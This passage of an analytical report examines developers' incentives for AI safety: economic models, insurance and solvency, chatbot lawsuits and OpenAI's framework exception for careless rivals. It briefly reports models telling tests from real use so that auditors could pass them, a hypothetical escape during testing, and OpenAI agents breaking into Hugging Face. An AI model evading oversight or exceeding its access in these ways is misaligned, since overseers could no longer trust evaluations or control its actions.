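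In the third row, the developer also has a reason to oppose a rule that binds only itself, so it should prefer a law that also covers its business customers. SB 1047 was fairly close to a rule that binds only the developer, because most companies that adapt a model would have spent too little for the bill to cover them. Meta's complaint that it might have to pay for what others did with its models fits this pattern.

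The companies would accept a rule only up to a certain strictness. If the law makes them contribute equally, both do best at a final safety level of 1 and still prefer the rule to no rule up to a level of 1.5. Beyond 2, they would abandon the product.

All these gains depend on buyers paying for safety. The formula doesn't include harm to bystanders, so if buyers cared only about performance, a safety rule would only add to the companies' costs. A fuller version of the model lets buyers value both performance and safety. The researchers solved 49,686 games with different rules and revenue splits, and again found rules that raised both companies' profits. These rules put roughly equal demands on the two companies.

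### Several companies that use the same model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between the companies that use the model. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies buy access to one provider's model to run their customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Next, each agency adds its own safety training, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money but don't directly cost the provider anything. The provider gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

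An agency's cost for each sale is

a + b / (safety data)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more training data prevents them. An agency's own data counts in full. The provider's data counts for less, because it is less relevant to travel.

#### Why the agencies do more than their industry would like

When an agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it can win customers from other agencies. Winning those customers raises its own profit but not the industry's, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

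Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. If the similarity of the agencies' services is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 1, two agencies each reach a safety level 15% above the one that would be best for the industry. With five agencies, the excess is 53%.

Even so, two agencies never exceed the safety level that would be best for companies and customers together, and that measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Competition also lowers profits, which makes safety less worthwhile. In the same example, each agency's safety level is about 17% lower with five agencies than with two.

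#### Why the provider may do too little

The provider pays for its safety training before it negotiates its fees, and the agencies then bargain for a share of the benefit. If the agencies pay by subscription and have as much bargaining power as the provider, the provider receives half of the value that its safety work creates, so it does too little of it. If the provider needs four times as much data to double the value to the agencies, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

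The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider for more training. But each negotiates alone and would benefit from any extra training the others paid for.

The shortfall isn't inevitable. If the provider serves many agencies, its work may be so valuable to them that they do no safety training of their own. Fierce competition can then make them willing to pay for more safety than the industry's total profit justifies, and the provider may supply it.

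#### What each kind of regulation changes

Tsoy compares several ways for a government to raise safety:

| Intervention | Effect on safety | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots | None if they already meet it; otherwise safety rises | Costs rise, and a very strict rule may make agencies stop using the model |
| Audit with a minimum standard for the provider's model | Final safety rises only if the standard exceeds what the provider and agencies already achieve together | The provider's profit falls, but a moderate standard can raise the industry's total profit |
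| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Fall |
| Subsidy for safety training | Rises if it goes to the companies whose training sets the final level | Rise, at public expense |

Under a moderate audit standard, the provider does more training and the agencies do less of their own, so the chatbots are exactly as safe as before. The industry gains because it is cheaper for the provider to do the work once for everybody. But the provider loses money, because it had already chosen the level of training that was most profitable for itself. Its customers therefore have a reason to lobby for the audit, and the provider has a reason to resist it.

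No minimum standard in Tsoy's model raises the provider's own profit, whereas the developer in the earlier game gained from a rule on both companies. The specialist in that game gives up half of any revenue its safety work brings in, so it does too little, and the developer benefits when the law makes it do more. In Tsoy's model, an agency pays a fee and keeps everything else its safety work earns, so it has no reason to do too little. Frontier developers usually charge business customers by usage or subscription, which is closer to Tsoy's arrangement. When selling to those customers, developers seem to have little reason to want regulation as a commitment device.

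Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model either. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition between specialists, but the formulas suggest a more specific reason. Without a rule, the specialist in the earlier model adds 0.25 to safety however safe the developer's AI already is, while an agency in Tsoy's model makes up whatever safety is missing until it reaches its own target. A weak rule in Tsoy's model therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to leave safety work to its customers. Whether such a rule would backfire in practice depends on which description fits real customers better, and neither work tests this with data.

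Tsoy assumes that the agencies are alike, that only one provider serves them, and that AI doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which would be hard to achieve. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an auditor could pass a model that behaves worse once customers have it. Most importantly, Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that more training data reliably reduces, not catastrophes.

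### Whether a developer could pay $20 billion

Trout's article on insurance is mainly about catastrophes. In the earlier illustration, a developer with $10 billion opposed a safety rule that a richer one supported, which suggests that support for such rules depends heavily on how many developers have enough money. Trout tests this by asking whether each company could pay an unexpected legal bill of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that insurers could cover for a single company. The largest policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

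| Company | Finances when Trout ran the test | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Net assets and yearly revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Yes |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024; valued at $300 billion | Only if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Revenue running at about $2 billion a year; valued at about $60 billion | Probably not, unless investors put in more money |
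| xAI | Revenue running at $100 million a year; valued at $80 billion | More likely than the other start-ups, because Elon Musk backs it |
| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral and Scale AI | Revenue running at between less than $10 million and about $900 million a year | Probably not |

A company with a high valuation may still lack the money to pay victims of an accident, because the valuation reflects what investors thought the shares were worth beforehand. Most of the start-ups' value lay in software, knowledge and staff, which creditors can't easily sell. Employees in California can also leave for a competitor, because the state doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Victims might not be able to collect from Musk's fortune either, since owners normally don't have to pay their company's debts.

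The figures date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger now. But even with higher revenue, a company that spends more than it earns can pay a large judgment only from its savings or with new investment. The projections that Trout cites had OpenAI losing as much as $14 billion in 2026. At that rate, a $20 billion judgment would have equalled well over a year of losses. A company in that position would need investors to keep backing it just after its model had caused a disaster.

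Trout had argued that developers' inability to pay was the main problem with their incentives. He changed his mind after the test because several of the largest developers could easily pay. He also doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He concludes that other pressures matter at least as much as the inability to pay.

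That is an appeal to intuition, and the test supports a narrower conclusion. Trout wants to know how much insurance could improve developers' behaviour, so he reasonably tests losses only up to the most that insurers could cover. A catastrophe could cost much more. Even Alphabet couldn't pay in full for the trillion-dollar accident in the earlier example of punitive damages. Insolvency may matter less than Trout once thought for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, but it remains a serious problem for the worst ones.

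### Failures that customers notice, and catastrophes

Trout sorts AI accidents by whom they hurt, and by how large and frequent they are:

| | Hurts the customer | Hurts bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A chatbot gives a user bad advice | A model reproduces a writer's copyrighted work |
| Rare, with more than $100 million in damage | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major computer platform | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

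(The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face was similar to the last example.)

Competition does the most to prevent small, frequent failures that hurt customers. For example, AI models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false information as fact. Buyers can compare hallucination rates on public tests, and banks and other cautious customers hesitate to use models they can't rely on. A developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business, so developers have a strong reason to try even without a law.

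However, customers don't notice every product failure. Few people know how a chatbot uses their data, and a chatbot can slowly reinforce a user's delusions without the user recognising the harm.

A developer that lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 will probably see no difference in its sales, because customers can't observe the change and the catastrophe probably wouldn't have happened that year anyway. Spending the same money on a more capable model brings a much more reliable return.

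Both mathematical models therefore apply better to harms that markets already discourage. Buyers in the game between the developer and the specialist pay for every improvement in safety, and Tsoy's travel agencies lose money whenever a chatbot makes a mistake. The findings are relevant to rules on chatbot accuracy, but less so to whether a developer would welcome a law against catastrophic risks.

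### What else weakens a developer's interest in safety

#### The race for market share

Investors valued OpenAI at roughly 75 times its yearly revenue and xAI at about 800 times, betting that the winners would dominate an enormous market. A start-up that depends on such investors may fail if it stops growing, and that danger is more immediate than the risk of a lawsuit over a catastrophe that may never happen.

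Trout draws here on research into companies that might go bankrupt. A company may be more careful than is best for society when lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it cuts spending on safety when the main threat is poor sales. He thinks poor sales are the main threat to many AI start-ups.

As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, he points to reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% said safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence suggests neglect, but it doesn't prove that competition caused it. A company without rivals might make the same choices if it thought the risks were small.

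#### Research that helps rivals

Safety research can be expensive, and competitors can often use the results. Suppose a new way of controlling AI agents costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million. The research is worth $200 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. If a law made each developer contribute $20 million, each would end up $20 million ahead. A self-interested developer should therefore welcome such a law, provided the results benefit everyone. The argument applies best to new and uncertain methods, since companies already have good reason to refine techniques that make their current products more useful.

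#### Shared reputation and the most confident developer

Developers share a reputation, as nuclear operators did, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. Trout adds that developers would need to watch one another even if they all wanted only to do good. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and one mistake is enough to cause a disaster. If ten developers judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives a careful company a reason to want outside checks on its rivals, even if it trusts their motives.

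#### Expected government rescue

Governments find it hard to promise convincingly that they won't help a company after a disaster, particularly if they consider its industry vital to the economy or national security. They can reduce the company's expected losses by saving it from bankruptcy, cleaning up the damage, compensating victims or offering it cheap loans.

Government help for the companies involved appears to have been quite limited after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, so developers can't count on being rescued. Trout also notes that a government that responds to an accident with harsh regulation is less likely to rescue the company. Developers therefore fear political backlash most when they don't expect the government to protect them.

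#### Overconfidence

People, including managers, often treat very small risks as zero or assume that their own risk is below average. Trout expects this problem to be worse in a young industry that has never had a catastrophe. In the earlier illustration, testing was worth $250 million to a developer that could pay for all the harm. If its founder thought an accident was ten times less likely than it really was, both with and without testing, testing would seem worth only $25 million, a quarter of its cost. The founder would then oppose the rule even though it was in the company's interest.

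#### What insurance could change

Trout doesn't measure any of these problems, so his view that they outweigh insolvency is a judgment. He proposes addressing them with a law that requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own jointly. Higher premiums alone wouldn't end the race, because developers would still face much the same choice between safety and speed. The insurer would help mainly by setting safety conditions and paying for research, since it has no stake in which of its customers wins.

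Trout thinks the requirement could even raise developers' profits by preventing an accident that would turn the public against AI. But he doubts that developers would set up such a scheme on their own, for much the same reasons that they don't do enough safety research. If he is right, a rule could benefit the industry even if few companies asked for it.

### A foreign rival outside the rule

None of the three works includes a foreign competitor that a domestic rule doesn't cover, but one could be added to the mathematical models. In the game between the developer and the specialist, the rule on both companies raised each one's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. If the rule also caused a foreign product to take more than one-eighth of their revenue, while the cost of complying stayed the same, both companies would be better off without the rule.

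The companies might not lose much from regulation. Buyers in this model pay more for a safer product, so regulation could help the companies compete abroad. They would be more likely to lose customers if regulation delayed their product, but the model doesn't include delays.

Suppose a rule slightly raises the cost of each sale for Tsoy's travel agencies. If it covers all five agencies in the earlier example, none gains an advantage over the others. If it covers only one because the other four are foreign companies, that agency loses about 2.3 times as much profit as it would if the rule covered all five. With just one foreign rival, it loses about 1.3 times as much as it would if the rule covered both. An agency might therefore accept a rule in a mostly domestic market but oppose the same rule in an international one.

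Foreign rivals also complicate the argument about shared reputation. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened opposition to nuclear power in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland. A serious accident with a Chinese model could likewise turn Americans against AI, and an accident with an American model could do the same in China. A domestic rule can protect developers from careless rivals at home, but not from the effects of accidents abroad.

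## Lawsuits and insurers (2024 to 2026)

Self-interest can make a developer careful only if the developer loses something when an accident happens. Whether American courts would impose such losses was mostly theoretical until October 2024, when the mother of a dead teenager sued a chatbot company. Two years later, OpenAI alone faced suits from at least ten states and, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), dozens of private plaintiffs.

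### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. The chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press. She argued that the company had designed the app to manipulate users and released it to children anyway.

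Character Technologies mainly argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that the chatbot was a service, not a product. The second argument matters because strict liability can apply to products but usually not to services. The Hangzhou court also relied on this distinction.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A claim about a missing age check is clearly about the app itself. A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user says is harder to classify, because the company trained it into the model but users encounter it only in the chatbot's replies.

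Conway also said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis of this point cursory. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Futurism reports, but kept Google and the founders in the case. So Google still had to defend itself, even though it hadn't sold the app to anyone.

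In July 2025 Conway refused to let the company appeal early. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity. Scenarica's *The Warning Label* adds that the deal was part of a package covering cases in four states. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes her as finding that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, treats the question as still open. Both readings are defensible because she was deciding only whether the claims could proceed.

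### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Their son, who was 16, had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the parents accuse the company of distributing a defective product, putting profit before children's safety and failing to warn parents.

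OpenAI replied that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms of service forbid asking for advice about self-harm and warn against relying on the chatbot as the only source of truth. The company also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

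If the misuse defence works, it will weaken the incentive to build safer chatbots, because a company could protect itself by adding a prohibition to its terms of service at almost no cost. The carmaker in the Taizhou case could similarly protect itself by improving the manual. If a court instead expected companies to plan for distressed teenagers, who are unlikely to study the terms, companies would have more reason to change the chatbot itself.

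Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and early in 2026 the California courts brought twelve cases together before one judge in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to this. The motion covered eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight relied on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can count as carelessness, and cited California's law against encouraging suicide. Because one judge supervises the exchange of evidence, a damaging internal document that one family obtains can help the others too.

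OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". Early in 2026, according to Mondaq, the court in *Raine* had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it had caused his death. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI in a federal court in Florida. There too, the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

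#### Proving that a chatbot has a defect

Even if a court treats AI as a product, a plaintiff alleging a defective design must show in many states that a safer design was feasible. With an AI model, nobody can point to the faulty line of code. The National Law Review points out that showing a feasible safer design is hard for AI, and quotes Anthropic's Amodei saying that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does.

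Plaintiffs can get around this by targeting the safeguards around the model. The November suits asked for chats to end when a user discusses self-harm and for ChatGPT to alert an emergency contact, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A jury can understand that an alarm was missing without understanding how a neural network works. But such suits encourage developers to add alarms and filters, and give them much less reason to research why the model behaved as it did.

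#### Bystanders can sue too

Some of the cases involve victims who never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate and his have filed separate suits claiming that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to drop his estate's case because hers was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable to either estate.

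Adams was a bystander and had no subscription to cancel, but her estate could still sue because her son left a record of his conversations with the chatbot. There is also a record in the Florida State case, where prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's chats. A chat log largely removes one obstacle that van der Merwe and colleagues described in 2024, the difficulty of identifying which model was involved. It doesn't prove that the person would have acted differently without the chatbot.

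### Florida and the states that followed

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026), but the suit relies mainly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information.

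A deception claim avoids the hardest parts of the private suits. Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and the law applies to services as well as goods. But a company can answer a pure deception claim by promising less. Florida's other counts, which attack the design of ChatGPT and the lack of testing, would be harder to answer by changing marketing claims.

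The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court treated 20,000 children as 20,000 violations, the maximum would be $200 million. That would be a large sum for one state to collect, but only about 0.02% of the $850 billion at which investors valued OpenAI, according to the complaint.

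Florida also wants Altman to pay personally, arguing that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. A manager who takes part in a wrong can be personally liable for it. That risk could influence an executive who has little to fear from the company's losses.

#### An injunction that quotes the defendant

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). To support his request, he cited OpenAI's own recent requests for government action in his motion, arguing that the company had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model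 development* reports that the judge had not yet ruled.

This gives developers a reason to keep quiet about risk. If an executive says publicly that AI development needs limits, opposing lawyers may quote the statement in a motion against his company, while a rival who said nothing is unaffected.

Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that OpenAI responded that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry—not just one company". The argument from self-interest predicts this response, but any defendant might say the same, and the statement doesn't commit OpenAI to a particular rule.

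#### Eight more states, then Texas

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. The states share the same lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states complain of dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

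They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some want OpenAI to delete data it took from minors. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). Texas brought its own consumer-protection suit later that month (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The state suits are only weeks old, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) came out on 4 December, before they had much time to develop.

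In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child through the design of their apps, and the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal but has offered $18 billion to settle child-safety claims, an offer that only Florida and New Mexico rejected. AI developers may have a weaker defence than Meta, because Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from claims over what other people post, but a chatbot writes its own answers.

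The law professor Eric Goldman warned after Conway's ruling that such early successes might give plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). But he thought it equally possible that lawsuits would overrun the AI industry.

| Case | Main legal theory | Main defence | Is the chatbot a product? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (October 2024) | Defective design, negligence | Free speech; a service | Yes, for claims about the app's design | Settled in January 2026 |
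| Raine (August 2025) | Defective design, failure to warn | Misuse; a service | No ruling as of early 2026 | One of the coordinated California cases |
| Florida (June 2026) | Deception, negligence, strict liability, nuisance | ChatGPT isn't responsible for the Florida State shooting | No ruling as of September | Injunction request undecided in late September |
| Eight states (October 2026) | Deception, nuisance, privacy | Existing safeguards | No ruling as of mid-October | Pending in eight state courts |

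### Did the suits make chatbots safer?

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products soon after families sued. Other things happened in the same weeks.

| Date | Lawsuits and other pressure | Changes to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces new limits for minors |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
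| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about chatbots and children | |
| 16 September 2025 | Raine's father and Garcia testify to the Senate | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages and stop ChatGPT discussing suicide with minors |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs a California law on companion chatbots | |
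| 14 October 2025 | | Altman says OpenAI will relax its mental-health restrictions |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general demand stronger safeguards from AI companies | |
| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages |

Thubron says OpenAI made several of these changes because of the Raine suit. The timing is consistent with that, since OpenAI promised parental controls the day the family sued and delivered them about a month later. But during that month OpenAI also faced a Senate hearing, a federal inquiry and a great deal of bad press, and California's legislature was passing a bill. Any of these could have been enough to prompt the changes. Character.AI released its first limits the day Garcia sued, so it must have been working on them beforehand, perhaps because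 it already knew about Setzer's death.

Meta wasn't a defendant in either case, but in October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. The Federal Trade Commission had questioned Meta and other companies, and journalists had criticised Meta's chatbots that summer. So a company could be moved to act without a family suing it over a chatbot-related death.

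The public learned what ChatGPT had written to Adam Raine largely because his parents included it in their complaint. Even if OpenAI acted only out of fear for its reputation, the suit helped create that fear. Lawsuits and publicity are probably too closely tied to separate their effects using the dates.

The table shows that the pressure had limits. While the Raine case was pending, OpenAI announced that it would loosen its mental-health restrictions because they had made ChatGPT less useful to other users. It kept the protections for minors. This suggests that a developer will accept limits on users who bring in little revenue and attract a lot of sympathy, but will resist limits on paying adults. The changes also didn't end the complaints. Florida said in June 2026 that a child could still open an account with a false date of birth, though OpenAI had begun estimating ages by then.

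Lawsuits may produce better evidence. Defendants may have to hand over records of design decisions and internal tests long before trial, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains, and the cost and embarrassment can push them to settle even a case they expect to win. Records showing that an executive approved parental controls because of expected damages would be much stronger evidence than two dates close together.

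### What insurers did

Insurers could turn the risk of lawsuits into regular premiums. According to Trout, they can charge careless companies more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them without certain precautions, and decline claims if they break the conditions. Insurers in other industries have also lobbied for stricter regulation of their customers. But insurance can also make a company less careful, as Shavell warned, so it makes AI safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

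Many insurers have instead tried to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them.

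A smaller group of insurers has instead begun to cover AI risks. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers businesses if their AI tools make costly mistakes. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells cover for AI agents and checks them against its own safety standard. These policies are mainly for businesses that use or adapt AI, so they put little direct pressure on the developers of frontier models.

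Frontier developers have struggled to buy much insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the $20 billion bill in Trout's test. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to settle claims.

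#### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

An invented example shows the difficulty. An insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI mistake that costs $1 million. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims, or $100 million, and the total will almost never exceed $150 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that hits them all. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year.

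Most insurers couldn't survive that year, so they exclude the risk or cap what they will pay. Trout says ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, which is why he proposes a specialised insurer. An insurer might lobby for safety rules if it had billions at stake in frontier AI, but insurers that have excluded AI have no reason to.

#### The lesson from cybersecurity

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argued in August 2025 that liability and insurance may do little for AI safety, because they have done little for computer security. Companies have faced lawsuits over stolen data for years, and many buy insurance against them. But insurers have struggled to learn which precautions work, partly because attackers keep changing their methods.

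Liability can make that problem worse. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating a breach so that the findings would stay confidential. The lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a full report, in case a plaintiff got hold of it, so the company's own engineers learned less about what had gone wrong. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes encouraged box-checking, helped customers hide information, or underpriced risk to win business.

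An AI developer that feared a suit like Raine's might likewise study its chatbot's effect on distressed users less closely. But there are far fewer frontier developers than companies with computer networks, so an insurer could examine each developer thoroughly. Schwarcz and Wolff's comparison is more persuasive about today's insurance, which several competing insurers sell with little access to the models, than about Trout's proposal for a single insurer with the power to inspect.

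Investors may supply some of the discipline that insurers don't. OpenAI was preparing for a public listing when the eight states sued, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose its important lawsuits and main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. But shareholders care about what an accident would cost the company, and they can lose no more than the value of their shares.

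### Identifiable victims and catastrophes

Most of the private suits involve a known victim and a saved conversation. After a catastrophe there might be neither, and the developer might not be able to pay for the damage.

The states have begun to act on risks beyond harm to individual users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 states demanded an explanation from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The October suits went further than this request for information. Iowa included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the eight states asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

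If a judge granted that order, a state court would decide how one company may train frontier models, but the order would not bind its rivals. The court would also be using consumer and nuisance law to prevent a disaster, whereas American courts have mostly dealt with AI harm by considering compensation afterwards. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, but those suits would still come after the harm.

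A developer's lawyers can now roughly estimate what another lawsuit over a teenager's death might cost, using the settlements AI developers have reached and the sums social media companies have paid. They have no verdicts or settlements, and hardly any insurance premiums, from which to estimate the cost of a model helping to kill thousands of people. An executive who thinks such a disaster very unlikely can therefore put its expected cost close to zero.

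## Rivalry and national security as reasons to relax rules (2025 and 2026)

Because lawsuits put little pressure on developers over catastrophic risks, much of the protection against those risks comes from policies the companies write for themselves. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed those policies to account for rivals that take fewer precautions. Over the same period, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI, arguing in part that state rules would help China.

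### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches "High" ability in any of these areas, OpenAI promises not to release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

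The policy has an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns, "we may adjust our requirements". Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to:

- rigorously confirm what the rival had done
- conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announce the change publicly
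- keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it

OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards do less good when a rival is careless. In an invented example, only OpenAI has a model that could help with a devastating cyberattack, and its safeguards cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 0.2%. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, criminals switch to it, and the chance returns to about 2% whatever OpenAI does.

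That is a sensible argument about harm to society, but a developer that mainly worried about paying for its own accidents would have little reason to relax. If a criminal used ChatGPT in the attack, the victims could still sue OpenAI, however reckless its rival had been. The exception makes more sense for a company that also worries about losing customers to a less restricted product. A careless rival could even weaken the threat of lawsuits if courts judge developers against the market average, as the Hangzhou court did.

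Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exception drew criticism. A single reckless release could let every developer with a similar policy relax its rules at once. OpenAI tried to limit this risk by promising to stay more careful than the rival, but that ties its minimum standard to the least careful company. OpenAI would also judge whether it had met its own conditions. Its leaders make the final decision and can act without the internal safety group, though the board may reverse them.

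### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

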